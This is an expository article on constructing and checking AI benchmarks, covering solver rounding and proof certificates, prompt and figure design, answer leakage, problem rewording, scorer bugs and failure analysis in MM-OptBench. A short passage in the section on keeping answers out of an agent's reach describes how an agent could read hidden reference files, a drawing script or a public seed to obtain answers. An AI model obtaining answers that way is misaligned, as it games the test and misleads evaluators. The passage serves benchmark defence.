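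An exact method can still produce an inexact answer on a computer. Almost all solvers for problems with all-or-nothing decisions use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed precision, and accept small violations of the constraints. They therefore cannot guarantee that rounding has not affected the result, according to *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025), which describes a widely used open-source solver.

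Small violations can change the reported optimum. Suppose a warehouse problem uses a variable y that is 1 if a warehouse is open and 0 if it is closed, and limits shipments from the warehouse to 1,000,000 × y. A solver with a tolerance of one millionth will treat y = 0.000001 as zero. The limit then allows one unit to leave a warehouse that counts as closed, and the plan avoids almost all the cost of opening it. The reported optimal cost is lower than any real plan could achieve, so an AI model that solves the problem correctly will not match it. Replacing 1,000,000 with a smaller number, such as the warehouse's actual capacity, makes this less likely.

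SCIP 10.0, released in November 2025, has a mode that stores numbers as exact fractions and allows no tolerances. Hojny and colleagues compared it with the ordinary mode on a standard set of problems, with a limit of two hours per run. Of the 350 runs that at least one mode completed, the ordinary mode completed 342 and the exact mode 161. The exact mode was about ten times slower overall. That would be a serious drawback for industrial problems, but probably acceptable for a benchmark whose items take a few seconds each.

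If a solver reaches its time limit with a plan whose objective value is 9 and a lower bound of 7, the true minimum could be anything from 7 to 9. The plan is usable, but 9 is not a safe reference answer. MM-OptBench discards such candidates. This keeps the answer key sound, but it means the benchmark cannot measure how models perform on problems that its solvers cannot solve to proven optimality in the time allowed.

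A solver can report success even when the plan and the bound don't match exactly. In Hojny and colleagues' tests on nonlinear problems, a problem counts as solved once the two are within 0.01% of each other. For a cost of 50,000, that allows an error of about 5. MM-OptBench's scorer normally allows a difference of only one millionth. A benchmark that combined a loose stopping rule with such a strict scorer could reject a model's answer for being better than the reference, so the two settings have to be compatible. Li and colleagues make one such adjustment for some location problems, rounding the stored optimum to four decimal places and widening the scorer's tolerance to 0.001.

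### Solver bugs and certificates

Solvers are complicated programs, and *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (2026) calls the constant search for faster methods "an excellent breeding ground for bugs". *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) reports several bugs in widely used tools. In its default configuration, version 3.4 of clasp, a solver for logical rules, reported that a problem with two solutions had none. The same bug made clasp report a wrong optimum for another problem. It found a better solution when it translated the rules differently.

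For a benchmark, the worst solver errors are false reports that no solution exists, or that none is better than the one found. A simple check will expose an invalid solution, but these reports can't be checked that way. With this error, a generator that discards impossible items would only lose a good one. In UnsolvableQA, it would put a solvable puzzle among the unsolvable ones, and a model that solved it would be marked wrong.

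The best remedy is proof logging, in which the solver produces a proof along with its answer and a separate program checks each step. The checker can be much simpler than the solver because it does not have to search. The main tracks of the annual competition for logical solvers have required such proofs for several years, according to *Certified Branch-and-Bound MaxSAT Solving (Extended Version)* (2025).

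A certificate for the three-node network could consist of the plan that costs 9 and one line of algebra:

2 × [f(AB) + f(AC)] + [f(BC) + f(AC)] − f(AB) = f(AB) + f(BC) + 3 f(AC)

The right-hand side is the total cost. The first bracket is A's supply and the second is C's demand. Both equal 4, so the left-hand side is 8 + 4 − f(AB). Since f(AB) is at most 3, the cost is at least 9. The checker only has to confirm the arithmetic, regardless of how the solver found the multipliers.

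SCIP's certificates work similarly. Each contains the problem in exact numbers, a solution, the claimed bounds and a list of steps that prove them. A step may combine earlier inequalities, round a limit when all the quantities must be whole numbers, or split the proof into cases. One of the available checkers has been formally verified, which means its code has been mathematically proven correct. The main certificate does not cover SCIP's initial simplification of the problem, so checking it could miss an error made at that stage.

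Certificates have caught solver errors. *Efficient and Reliable Hitting-Set Computations for the Implicit Hitting Set Approach* (2025) used proof logging in a method that repeatedly calls an optimiser. Gurobi wrongly reported finding the optimum nine times, on four different problems, and an exact version of SCIP that predates the 10.0 release gave four wrong results. Exact arithmetic removes rounding errors but not programming errors. Writing the proofs added a median of 10.7% to the running time, but checking them took nearly six times as long as solving the problems. At that ratio, checking all of MM-OptBench would take about three and a half hours of processor time. Its item folders contain reference solutions but no certificates of this kind.

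Checkers can be wrong too. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* found some that accepted proofs of impossibility for solvable problems. It also describes a subtler failure. A user gave a solver a temporary constraint and then withdrew it, but the solver kept applying it, reported a contradiction and produced a proof. A formally verified checker accepted the proof because it was valid for the problem with the constraint still in place. The remedy is for the checker to read the original problem directly and confirm that the proof is about that problem.

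### A correct answer to a different problem

No certificate can establish that the solver's version of a problem matches the prompt. *RPX* (2026) certifies when one optimisation model is a faithful rewriting of another, but explicitly relies on separate checks for the translation from ordinary language. The solution for the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, for example, includes the fraction 8/3 as an intermediate step. If the prompt allowed only whole numbers at every step, the puzzle would be impossible, but a solver that permits fractions would still label it solvable. The item would have drifted even though the solver calculated correctly.

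The solver may also check too little. *TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI models can turn English descriptions into specifications in TLA+, a language for describing how computer systems behave. A program called a model checker then explores every state that the specified system can reach, using a reference configuration that fixes certain values and may name properties to test. The result is exact for that configuration. But of the 403 reference specifications that come with a configuration, 112 name no property, so the model checker confirms only that they run. The other 291 are checked against at least one property, but passing that check does not show that a model's specification behaves like the reference.

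A specification that does almost nothing can also pass a weak check. Bisharat and colleagues first removed 46 reference specifications with only one reachable state, because any model would pass on them. Three leading models produced 300 outputs for the remaining 100 system specifications, and 30 passed. Nine of the 30 never left their starting state, although the reference systems do. Another nine were checked only for correct data types. Counting just the 12 more meaningful passes lowers the success rate from 10.0% to 4.0%.

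An even stricter test lowers the rate to 1.7%, but that figure is hard to interpret. The test replaces the checked property with one that is always true and counts a pass only if the specification then fails. But loosening a condition that already holds should not normally cause a failure. The test also counts 12 passes as failures because it cannot be applied to them.

Other failures came from information missing from the prompt. The configuration refers to parts of a specification by name, and the model has to use the same names without seeing the configuration. One model described an hour clock in valid TLA+ but called its main formula "Spec", while the configuration used "HC". It also added a constant that had no value in the configuration. Mismatched names accounted for 64% of the three models' failures. When the team put the required names in the prompt and ran the models again, the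 success rate rose from 10.0% to 18.7%.

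## Writing the prompt and drawing the figure from the record

A renderer can use everything in the source record, so its designers must decide how much to show the tested model. The prompt and figure must contain everything needed to determine the answer, but TLA+-Bench's prompts left out names that the hidden configuration required. The prompt and figure must also not give the answer away, or a model could pass without solving the problem.

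### One scene, an image and an answer

Johnson, Li and colleagues (2016), in *CLEVR*, described an early large benchmark built from a common record. It has nearly a million questions about 100,000 pictures of cubes, spheres and cylinders. The record for each picture, called a scene graph, lists three to ten objects with their shape, size, colour, material and position. A 3D graphics program draws the picture from the scene graph, and a small program run on the same scene graph computes the answer. For "How many red things are there?", that program is

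count(filter_color(red, scene()))

It takes all the objects in the scene, keeps the red ones and counts them.

The question and its program come from a pair of templates. The text template is "How many COLOUR MATERIAL things are there?", and the matching program template filters by colour and by material before counting. The generator puts the same values into both. If it chooses red and leaves the material blank, it drops the material from both the text and the program, which gives the question and program above.

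The picture must also show enough to answer the question. Johnson and colleagues required every object to be at least partly visible and left small gaps between the objects' centres, so that it is clear which of two objects is further left. They found it difficult to match the everyday meaning of words such as "behind", which depends on viewpoint and context, so they used a geometric rule instead. One object counts as behind another if it is further along the camera's line of sight, measured on the ground. The questions don't state this rule, so a reader could still disagree with the answer in a close case.

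The generator rejects questions that do not have exactly one answer. For example, it rejects "What color is the cube to the right of the sphere?" if several cubes are to the right of the sphere. It also rejects the question if the scene contains only one cube, because a model could then answer it without finding the sphere.

A question can also give away its answer through patterns across the whole benchmark. Johnson and colleagues discarded some questions to make the possible answers to each type of question roughly equally common, then trained a model on the questions alone, without the pictures. The model did no better than chance on questions about an object's colour, but it correctly answered 60% of the yes-or-no questions about whether an object was present, where chance is 50%, and 42% of the counting questions. It probably beat chance on the yes-or-no questions because a scene is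 less likely to contain a "large red cube" than a "red cube", so longer descriptions more often go with the answer "no", a pattern that nobody could find by inspecting items one at a time.

The scene graph also helped the team find shortcuts within items. If a question asks for the colour of the cube behind the cylinder and every cube in the scene is brown, a model can answer without finding the cylinder. To detect such cases, Johnson and colleagues removed steps from each question's program and ran it again, looking for the shortest version that gave the same answer. Models made more errors as this shortest version grew longer, but the length of the original program made no clear difference.

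These precautions did not keep the benchmark difficult for long. According to *DDRprog* (2018), new model designs "quickly solved the task".

### Dividing a problem between text and figure

MM-OptBench's pictures must not show any part of the solution. Li and colleagues chose a different kind of picture for each type of problem, so the rule applies differently to each.

| Problem | What the figure shows | What it leaves out |
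|---|---|---|
| Warehouse location | Possible sites, opening costs, customers, demands and the area each site can serve | Which sites to open and which customers they serve |
| Job scheduling | The steps of each job in order, with the machine and time each step needs | Start times and the order of work on each machine |
| Power stations | Costs, demand and output ranges | When each generator runs and how much it produces |
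| Shortest round trip | The cities and their positions | The route |
| Graph colouring | A grid marking which points are connected | The colours |

The text gives the rules for interpreting the picture. In the warehouse example, a site can serve only the customers inside its circle, and the cost of serving them depends on straight-line distance. The numbers appear only in the picture, so a model needs both the text and the picture to calculate the cost.

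The scheduling example shows how easily a figure can reveal too much. It has three jobs and three machines, and the goal is to finish all the jobs as early as possible. Job 3 needs 8 units of time on one machine, then 5 on another and 8 on the last, so no schedule can finish before 8 + 5 + 8 = 21. A schedule can finish at exactly 21 if machine 3 processes job 3 first, then job 2, then job 1. People usually draw schedules as Gantt charts, with bars along a time axis. A Gantt chart of the best schedule would reveal the answer, and so would an empty chart whose axis stopped at 21. A model could then submit a program that just returned 21, and the scorer would accept it. MM-OptBench avoids this by drawing each job as a row of labelled blocks with no time axis.

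A picture can contain all the data and still be too crowded to read. For dense networks, Li and colleagues move some of the numbers into a separate table, and on route maps they leave out the lines between cities. The image checksums cannot detect crowding or leaked solutions, so the team relies partly on human reviewers to catch both. The team lists leaked solutions and mismatches between text and picture among the remaining risks.

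One way to test whether a prompt is complete is to have a model reconstruct the data from it, then compare the result with the record. Li and colleagues do this for items that a model has failed. An exact match is good evidence that the prompt contained the data, but it doesn't reveal a missing instruction, such as the unstated goal in the minimum-cost-flow text.

### Keeping answers out of an agent's reach

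An agent that can open files may find the answer even if the prompt doesn't reveal it. In MM-OptBench, the script that draws the picture is in the same folder as the picture, and the reference files are in a neighbouring folder. This was safe in Li and colleagues' tests because the models received only the text and the images. But if someone adapted the benchmark for agents and copied the whole item to the agent's computer, the agent could read the solution. Copying only the picture folder would still expose the drawing script, which the agent could read instead of the picture.

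Scoring carries a similar risk, because each model submits a program for the scorer to run. If that program could open the reference files, it could copy the stored optimum. Li and colleagues run submissions in an isolated environment.

*PowerBench* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) was designed for agents from the start. It has 300 questions about 761 simulated devices in an electricity system, with about 13 million hourly sensor records and 24,939 reports. The agent has five tools for listing, searching and reading files, extracting sensor data and doing calculations in Python. The tools cannot change files or open anything outside the material assigned to the question, and the Python tool has no access to the file system or the internet. The reference answers are in private records that none of the tools can reach.

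Hiding the answer files may not be enough if the generator is public. The PowerBench paper gives the random seed for the question set, and the benchmark's code is meant to be public too. An agent with internet access could download the code and data, run the generator with that seed and reproduce the answers. PowerBench prevents this by keeping the agent offline. A benchmark that needs internet access would have to keep its seed secret instead.

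### Fixed templates and rewording

Fixed templates are the safest way to write the text. CLEVR has 90 question types with an average of four text templates each, so a person could check all of the roughly 360 templates against their programs. *The Artificial Intelligence Cognitive Examination* (2025), a survey of tests that combine images and text, credits this design with reducing ambiguity in both questions and labels. The drawback is that each template produces many nearly identical sentences, though Johnson and colleagues added some variety by asking crowd workers to reword the templates and by using synonyms for shapes, colours and materials.

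A language model can reword each item separately, but it may change the problem. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this risk in *RePro* by comparing ways of rewriting problems from GSM8K and from MATH, a collection of competition problems at five levels of difficulty. Rewriting is meant to stop models from relying on answers they memorised in training.

The table compares three earlier methods with a new one, RePro. Auto-Dataset generates new questions similar to the originals. ITD rewords a question and is meant to preserve its numerical relationships. VarBench turns the question into a template, generates a program that computes the answer, and changes the numbers. RePro keeps a rewritten problem only if a computer has checked a proof of its answer. The yield in the table is the share of original problems for which a method produced a new item.

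| Method | Correct answers, GSM8K | Correct answers, MATH | Yield, GSM8K | Yield, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-Dataset | 87.1% | 80.0% | 100% | 100% |
| ITD | 89.1% | 81.2% | 100% | 100% |
| VarBench | 95.1% | 87.4% | 99.6% | 58.8% |
| RePro | 100% | 100% | 88.3% | 59.2% |

Most of the faulty items would have looked fine to someone who read only the question. All of ITD's GSM8K questions were clear and 99.2% were solvable, but about one in nine had a wrong reference answer.

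VarBench is the closest of the earlier methods to a benchmark built from a common record, because it puts the same numbers into the question and the program. It also had the fewest wrong answers of the three. Using the same numbers in both places cannot prevent its remaining errors, in which the program runs normally but calculates the wrong thing, or the new numbers make no sense. For example, one question states that a week has 8 days and asks how many hours that makes. A program can return 8 × 24 = 192 without any error, but the 7 in the original question should not have been varied.

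RePro reaches 100% partly because it discards every item whose answer it cannot prove. Problems that are easier to rewrite do not explain its lead over the earlier methods. When Zhou and colleagues compared the methods on just the original problems that RePro had successfully converted, the earlier methods still had correct answers for only 81% to 97% of their GSM8K items and 87% to 89% of their MATH items.

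Even a correct rewording can change how hard a problem is. One original question says that two quadratic expressions "differ only in their constant term", while the rewritten one states outright that their other coefficients are the same. Some models did better on the rewritten problems, but many did worse. Qwen2-1.5B, a small model, lost 21.1 percentage points on the easiest MATH level. Memorisation may explain part of that drop, but the rewritten problems also differ in other ways, so the score alone cannot show how much.

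### A draft that does not contain the answer

In PowerBench, a program first produces a fact card, which contains the facts for the question but not the answer, and uses it with a template to write a draft. A language model that isn't being tested may then make the draft sound more natural. Programs reject the final wording if it contains the reference answer, hidden details of the calculation, or "unprotected conditions", which presumably means conditions that the rewording could have altered.

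One question concerns a backup power device at a converter station. The agent has to find a fault report, work out from its description whether the electrical load was high or low, and adjust an alarm threshold accordingly. It then has to determine whether the adjusted alarm would have gone off in the next 72 hours. The question provides the threshold multipliers: 0.8 for a high load, 1.2 for a low load and 0.9 otherwise. It also includes a rule that "low" takes priority if the report contains signs of both. Without that rule, two careful agents could reach different answers.

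The reference answer is that the load was low, the new threshold is 102 °C and the alarm stays silent. The question must therefore include the three multipliers without revealing which one applies. If the language model described the device as "lightly loaded", it would give away the first step, and a program that searched the text for "102" would not detect the leak.

Before accepting a question, Wang and colleagues recompute its answer from the published data and compare the result with the private reference answer, which can expose an error in the reference. But the calculation appears to start from the specified device, rule and time period, so it would not necessarily reveal that the question's final wording means something different from that specification.

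Programs also write the tables and fixed sections that make up most of the reports the agent reads. A language model may fill marked gaps with prose, but it may not invent faults, times or measurements. Some of that prose may affect the answer to the load question, which depends on how the report describes operating conditions. PowerBench therefore determines the load by applying a fixed list of keywords to the finished report. This bases the reference answer on the same words that the agent will read, even if the language model described the conditions in an unexpected way.

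### Proving the answer but not the wording

In RePro, the language model Qwen3-Max rewrites the original problem without solving it, then screens the new version for ambiguity and contradictions. A second model translates the problem into Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check proofs, and a third model searches for a proof. If Lean accepts the proof, a language model copies the answer from it without calculating anything further, and checks that this answer is the quantity the question asked for.

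In one rewritten problem, a student pays $16 for 4 sketchbooks with 80 sheets each, and the question asks for the cost per sheet in cents. The statement in Lean is equivalent to

(16 × 100) / (4 × 80) = 5.

Lean can prove that this equation is true. But like a solver's certificate, the proof does not show that the equation matches the question, because the English sentence has no formal definition. If the translation had left out the conversion to cents and stated that 16 / (4 × 80) = 0.05, Lean would still accept a proof of it, even though 0.05 is the cost in dollars.

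Zhou and colleagues therefore use a language model to check the wording against the formal statement for changed numbers, missing or extra conditions, and a different target quantity. They run the check three times and discard the item unless the model returns "Consistent" every time. They describe this as a screening step and "not a formal proof".

The three answers are also less independent than they may seem, because they all come from Qwen3-Max at a setting that makes its answers nearly repeatable. A mistake in one answer is likely to appear in the others. Qwen3-Max also wrote the new problem, so if it left an assumption unstated, it could make the same assumption when checking.

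Requiring a proof also excludes many harder problems. RePro converted 92.2% of the problems it tried at the easiest MATH level but only 33.7% at the hardest, and none of 30 problems from AIME, a difficult school competition. It used a small proof-writing model with at most three attempts per problem. Allowing three attempts instead of one raised the GSM8K yield from 76.2% to 88.3%, and a stronger model would probably raise the yields further. But better proofs would not make the comparison between the English and the Lean any more certain.

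A problem about a meeting point shows why that comparison matters. In the original, Annie and Barbara agree to meet at the midpoint between their locations, but Barbara has misread the map. The task is to find how far the x-coordinate of the planned meeting point is from where it should have been. In the rewritten version, Annie is at (−2, 7), and Carlos reports that he is at (4, −1) but is really at (6, −5). They "decide on a meeting point", but the text never mentions a midpoint.

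The reference answer is 1, which is correct if they meet halfway, because the midpoints have x-coordinates of 1 and 2. If they had agreed to meet where Carlos was, the answer would be 6 − 4 = 2. The question does not specify the meeting place, yet Zhou and colleagues present it as an example of a rewording that made the problem clearer. Their human reviewers judged all 600 of the RePro items they checked to be well defined, but this example suggests the true rate is slightly below 100%.

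## Scoring answers and tracing failures with the hidden record

A benchmark can produce a wrong score even when the question is clear and the hidden reference is correct, because the scorer has to recognise a correct answer in whatever form the model gives it. The scorer can look for an exact match with the stored answer, accept a number close to the reference, or check the submitted solution against the problem's constraints.

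### Exact match, tolerances and constraint checks

Suppose an item has three points, A, B and C, with connections from A to B and from B to C. The task is to colour each point red, blue or green so that connected points have different colours. B can have any of the three colours, and A and C can each have either of the other two, so there are 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 correct answers. If the hidden reference is "A red, B blue, C red" and the scorer requires an exact match, it rejects the other 11 correct answers. A scorer that checks the constraints, by comparing A with B and B with C, accepts all 12 and doesn't need a stored colouring.

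Exact match is safe if the question has only one correct answer, such as the smallest number of colours (2), or if a solver has proved that the solution is unique. It is usually too strict for calculated quantities, because a correct program may return 8.9999999997 instead of 9. A tolerance allows for such rounding errors.

MM-OptBench compares values for its optimisation items and checks constraints for items that only ask for an assignment satisfying a set of rules. Comparing values lets a model use any formulation and find any of several equally good plans, but it can let a faulty formulation pass. In the three-node network, the direct arc can carry 4 units and the best plan sends only 1 unit along it. A formulation that omits this limit still gives 9, but the same omission could give a wrong answer on another network. Li and colleagues acknowledge that some defects of this kind might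 appear only under broader testing.

Checking the constraints alone would not be enough for this item either, because sending all 4 units along the direct arc satisfies them but costs 12, which is more than the optimum. A scorer that accepts whole plans has to check the constraints, calculate the plan's cost from the record and compare that cost with the proven optimum.

Some benchmarks combine a constraint check with other marks. *ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) contains 100 olympiad problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of arrangements and counting. Half ask for a concrete object, such as a tiling, as well as a written proof. A language model grades the proof, and a program written for that problem checks the object. If the object fails, the benchmark lowers a high proof mark, because such proofs often asserted that an object existed without properly constructing it. The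 models also ranked differently on the two kinds of problem. Kimi-K2.6 was well behind GPT-5.5 on the problems that needed only a proof, but ahead on the construction problems when each model had four attempts.

Some questions have no known short witness that a scorer could check. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (Shu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) includes the task of proving that two networks differ in structure, not just in their labels. The scorer secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its labels and asks the model which network it came from. If the structures were the same, the model could only guess, and would be right half the time. The benchmark allows at most a 1 in 2²³ (about 1 in 8.4 million) chance of accepting a false claim, which is the chance of guessing correctly 23 times in a row.

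### One canonical answer for training

A generator can also produce training examples, and there are good reasons to store just one answer for each. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, present 50 generators of problems in mathematics, logic, planning and other fields. In the main kind of training they study, a model sees a problem with one complete answer and learns to predict that answer piece by piece. An answer such as the set {2, 5, 9} can be written in six orders. If the training examples use these orders at random, the model cannot predict which number comes first, and the rest of the answer depends on that arbitrary choice.

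When a question has several correct answers, Reasoning Core stores a canonical one, chosen by a fixed rule. For example, it can store a set in sorted order and use a rule about the order of actions to choose among equally short plans.

The scorers accept any equivalent answer. They ignore the order of items in a set, execute plans to check that they work, compile proofs, and run tests on programs. The designers have to decide what "equivalent" means for each task. For example, when Reasoning Core compares two tables, it ignores the order of rows and columns but counts duplicate rows, so a table that lists a sale twice is not equivalent to one that lists it once.

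A benchmark can instead require the canonical form, but then the prompt has to include the rule that selects it. Otherwise the scorer will reject correct answers for breaking a convention that wasn't in the prompt, as some scorers do in Reasoning Gym, an earlier collection of generators.

### A correct reference and a wrong score

The scorer for LegalBench's tax questions shows how much damage a small mistake can do when the references are correct. The prompt for these 96 questions tells the model to state the amount first and does not forbid cents. The scorer deletes commas and decimal points, takes the first run of digits as a whole number p, and accepts it if

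|p / (r + 0.1) − 1| < 0.1,

where r is the reference. This is meant to accept answers within about 10% of the reference. But an answer with cents, such as the $259,487.13 mentioned earlier, becomes 100 times too large, so the scorer rejects it. For the same question it would accept $2,594.87, which is 100 times too small, because deleting the decimal point turns it into 259,487.

The formula also fails when the reference is 0, because p must then lie between 0.09 and 0.11, and no whole number does. Four of the 96 questions have a reference of 0, so no answer to them can pass. The 0.1 was presumably there to avoid dividing by zero.

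Xiao and Cai took one response per question from each of three models and scored the same responses with the original scorer and two corrected versions.

| Model | Accepted by the original scorer | With decimal points kept | With zero also handled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 5.5 | 8 of 96 | 87 | 91 |
| GPT6 Luna | 9 of 96 | 83 | 87 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 of 96 | 84 | 88 |

Most of the gain came from keeping the decimal point, because each model gave at least 76 of its 96 amounts with a decimal part. GPT6 Luna went from first place to last, although the differences are too small to rank the models. Keeping the decimal point without changing the formula would have introduced a new error when the reference is 0. The scorer would have accepted $0.10 while still rejecting $0.

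A scorer can also extract the wrong part of a response. The RuleArena Tax scorer takes the first amount that fits its pattern. One model's response ended with a refund of $16,387, which matches the corrected reference, but the phrase "the total tax owed is $0" appeared earlier. The scorer extracted the 0 and marked the answer wrong.

### Testing the scorer

The simplest test of a scorer is to submit the reference answers as if a model had written them. When Xiao and Cai did this with LegalBench's tax questions, the scorer accepted only 92 of 96, which exposes the fault in how it handles zero. The test works only if the reference answers go through the same steps as a model's answer, so Zhang and colleagues send each reference object to their checking program through the input channel that models use, and admit a problem only if the object passes.

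Submitting the reference answers to the scorer would not have revealed LegalBench's decimal fault, because those answers are in whole dollars. The scorer also has to accept other valid answers, such as $259,487.00. *EngiWorld* (2026), a benchmark of professional engineering tasks, tested its scorers with 80 solutions from an alternative solver and 5 alternative designs. The scorers accepted all 85. People had labelled the alternatives as valid before running the scorers, so the results could not influence the labels.

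*VerifierBench* (2026), which tests AI-written scorers, describes one that rejected valid solutions. The task allowed an agent to look up the history of a dispute, but the scorer's list of permitted actions left out that lookup. The AI that wrote the scorer had tested it without the lookup and had never confirmed that it accepted a complete valid solution.

Near misses test whether the scorer is too lenient. A source record makes them easy to produce, because a program can change one value and solve the problem again. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a test in which the reference program runs with one wrong input and returns a well-formed answer to a slightly different problem. Other tests shift a correct number by 0.99 and 1.01 times the permitted error, which puts it just inside and just outside the limit. After calibration, the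 scorers accepted all 7,065 valid answers and rejected all 28,808 invalid ones.

In the three-node network, a model that misread the capacity from A to B as 2 would answer 10 instead of 9. MM-OptBench's tolerance of one millionth would reject that answer, but LegalBench's formula would accept it, since 10 / 9.1 − 1 is about 0.099.

Existing scorers often let near misses through. *Veritas* (2026) reports tests of the official scorer for a set of tasks in which agents work with a database. On 89 tasks, the scorer accepted the reference solution and two equivalent ones, and rejected every near miss and an idle agent. On another 33, it rejected the idle agent but accepted at least one near miss, and it rejected 53% of near misses on average. On another 24, the reference solution doesn't change the database, so comparing final database states cannot distinguish a correct agent from an idle one.

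Scorers that search for a particular phrase are especially easy to fool. In a task from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark of office work, an agent must tell each manager the total cost of some equipment and whether the budget covers it. The scorer checks only whether the totals appear, so Xiao and Cai received full credit for replies that gave the wrong verdict on the budget. *Scientific Agents* (2026) describes a scorer for biology questions with a similar weakness. It rejected only 16 of 32 deliberately wrong answers, which included negations of the correct label and guesses that named two labels. Stricter rules did not change the scores of the actual model responses.

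The scorer must also give no credit when something crashes. *GameEngineBench* (2026), a coding benchmark, counts crashes, timeouts and missing results as failures. MM-OptBench does the same with submitted programs but gives each one 30 minutes, about five times the running time of the slowest reference solution, so that correct but slow code can still pass. If the checking program itself breaks, the model may not be at fault. Sileo and colleagues still give no credit, but they keep these failures separate from wrong answers.

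Leaving missing answers out of the average can inflate a score. The official scorer for ConditionalQA, a set of questions about policy documents, skips any question for which a model has no recorded answer. Xiao and Cai asked Gemma 4 31B all 285 questions, but 53 of its responses had no usable answer. The scorer averaged over the other 232 and gave a result of 58.0%. Counting the missing answers as zero lowers it to 47.2%.

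The tests may also be incomplete. One way to find out is to deliberately alter one of the scorer's checks and rerun the tests. If no verdict changes, the tests would not catch a mistake in that check. *VerifierBench* requires at least one verdict to change.

### Misread data or a faulty formulation

When a model returns the wrong cost for an MM-OptBench item, it may have misread the picture, left out a constraint or written code that does not work. The score is the same in each case, but the hidden record contains the data behind the picture, so it helps to distinguish these causes.

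Li and colleagues tested six general-purpose models and three small ones with extra training in mathematics. GPT-5.4 solved 52.1% of the items on the first attempt, averaged over five runs, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 51.3%. Their programs ran successfully more than 90% of the time, so most of their failures came from code that ran but gave a wrong answer.

Li and colleagues investigated the 3,302 failures in one typical run of the six general-purpose models. For each failure, they sent the model the same text and pictures again and asked it only to extract the data. The extracted data differed from the record in 62.1% of cases and matched it in 32.7%. The other 5.2% produced no usable result.

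In a separate test called oracle reading, the team gave the models the record as structured text, so the models no longer had to read the data from the pictures. The share of items solved rose from 29.4% to 51.7%.

| Model | Solved from text and pictures | Solved with the record supplied | Share of failures with wrong data in the later extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 74.2% | 82.0% |
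| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.5% | 69.1% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.8% | 67.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 18.1% | 42.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 16.5% | 31.3% | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.5V | 13.6% | 25.3% | 55.3% |
| All six | 29.4% | 51.7% | 62.1% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was nearly 28 percentage points behind Gemini when it had to read the pictures, but less than 2 points behind when it had the record. GPT-5.4 solved 38.7% of network problems from the pictures and 88.0% with the record, while Gemini solved 68.7% and 86.7%. GPT-5.4's main difficulty was probably reading the diagrams, though the ordinary scores alone would make it seem much worse than Gemini at formulating network problems.

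The extraction results are weaker evidence. Extraction is a separate request, so a model may read a number correctly in one request and incorrectly in the other. Some misreadings are also harmless. If a model reads the capacity of the direct arc as 5 instead of 4, its data do not match the record, but the lowest cost is still 9. Li and colleagues also requested extractions only after failures, so there is no way to know how often the models would have extracted wrong data for items they had solved.

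The oracle reading results suggest that misreading explains fewer failures than the 62.1% figure (2,049 of 3,302) implies. If misreading had been the only fault in those 2,049 cases, supplying the record should have removed about that many failures, but the total fell by only 1,043, to 2,259. GLM-4.5V had 373 failures with wrong extracted data, but supplying the record reduced its failures by only 91. In many cases the model probably could not have solved the problem even if it had read the picture correctly.

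Some of the improvement under oracle reading may come from the convenient format, since structured text labels every quantity and is easy to copy into a program. The submitted programs could provide more direct evidence of what a model read the first time, because the instructions require each program to include the item's data. An auditor could compare those numbers with the record, but this would be laborious because every program can name and arrange them differently.

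Of the 2,259 failures that remained when the record was supplied, 59.1% came from a wrong formulation or solving method and 30.3% from code that did not run properly. In the other 10.6%, the output was in a form the scorer could not use.

Error messages are a poor substitute for the hidden record when tracing failures. Li and colleagues asked three of the weaker models to revise their wrong answers once. Qwen3-VL-Plus's score rose from 18.1% to 21.9% when it reviewed its own work, and to 22.9% when it also received information such as error messages and the program's output. If a model misreads a capacity, its program can still run without error, so this feedback may not reveal the mistake.

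The three mathematics models solved none of the 780 items. With the record supplied, they solved one item between them. One of the models, MM-PRM, never returned a program in the required form. All three are small, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), so their results do not show whether training in mathematics helps with this kind of task.

### Results for newer models

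MM-OptBench tested nine models from early 2026 or before, and most of their developers have since released newer ones. A revision of the paper that cites work from October 2026 still covers the same nine, so it is unclear how much of the reading problem remains in newer models.

*ChemArgus* (2026), a chemistry benchmark published in October, gave some newer models the same problems with either images or written descriptions of the images. Kimi K3 scored 27.5% to 31.8% with images, depending on the measure, and 34.5% to 37.5% with descriptions. MiniMax M3 scored 27.3% to 27.9% with images and 26.2% to 29.1% with descriptions, so the descriptions made little difference. Both models' scores changed much less than the average gain in MM-OptBench. This comparison is rough, because the descriptions are not the exact data from which a program drew the images, and chemistry problems require different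 skills.

Newer models still lose marks after finding the right approach. Shu and colleagues analysed 40 tasks in which a model has to convince a checking program over several rounds, as in the test with two networks. GPT-5.6-Sol failed 16 tasks, but had identified the correct method in 8 of them. GPT-5.6-Terra failed 31, and had identified the correct method in 7. In these cases the models went wrong elsewhere, for example by breaking the rules of the exchange or misusing their tools.

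## Scaling up with question templates and simulated organisations

Solving all of MM-OptBench's items took less than an hour of processor time, but Li and colleagues estimate that the human work took 800 to 900 hours. That is a little over an hour per item, or more than 30 hours for each of the 26 subcategories. Most of the time went into writing generators and validators and checking pictures. The finished generators can produce more items with little extra work, but a new kind of problem needs a new generator.

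Two projects from 2026 use language models for part of this work. VeRA uses a model to turn existing questions into small generators. SynthCorp uses models to help simulate a company, then derives many different questions from the company's records.

### From one question to a family

VeRA converts a question into three parts, shown here for the problem in which Alice has 5 apples and gives 2 to Bob.

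| Part | Purpose | In the apples example |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Supplies the wording, with gaps | [Name 1] starts with [n] apples and gives [k] of them to [name 2]. How many are left? |
| Sampler | Fills the gaps | Picks two different names and whole numbers with 0 < k < n < 100 |
| Verifier | Checks the values and computes the answer | Confirms that the names differ and that 0 < k < n, then returns n − k |

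There are 4,851 permitted pairs of numbers, so this one question becomes thousands even before the names change.

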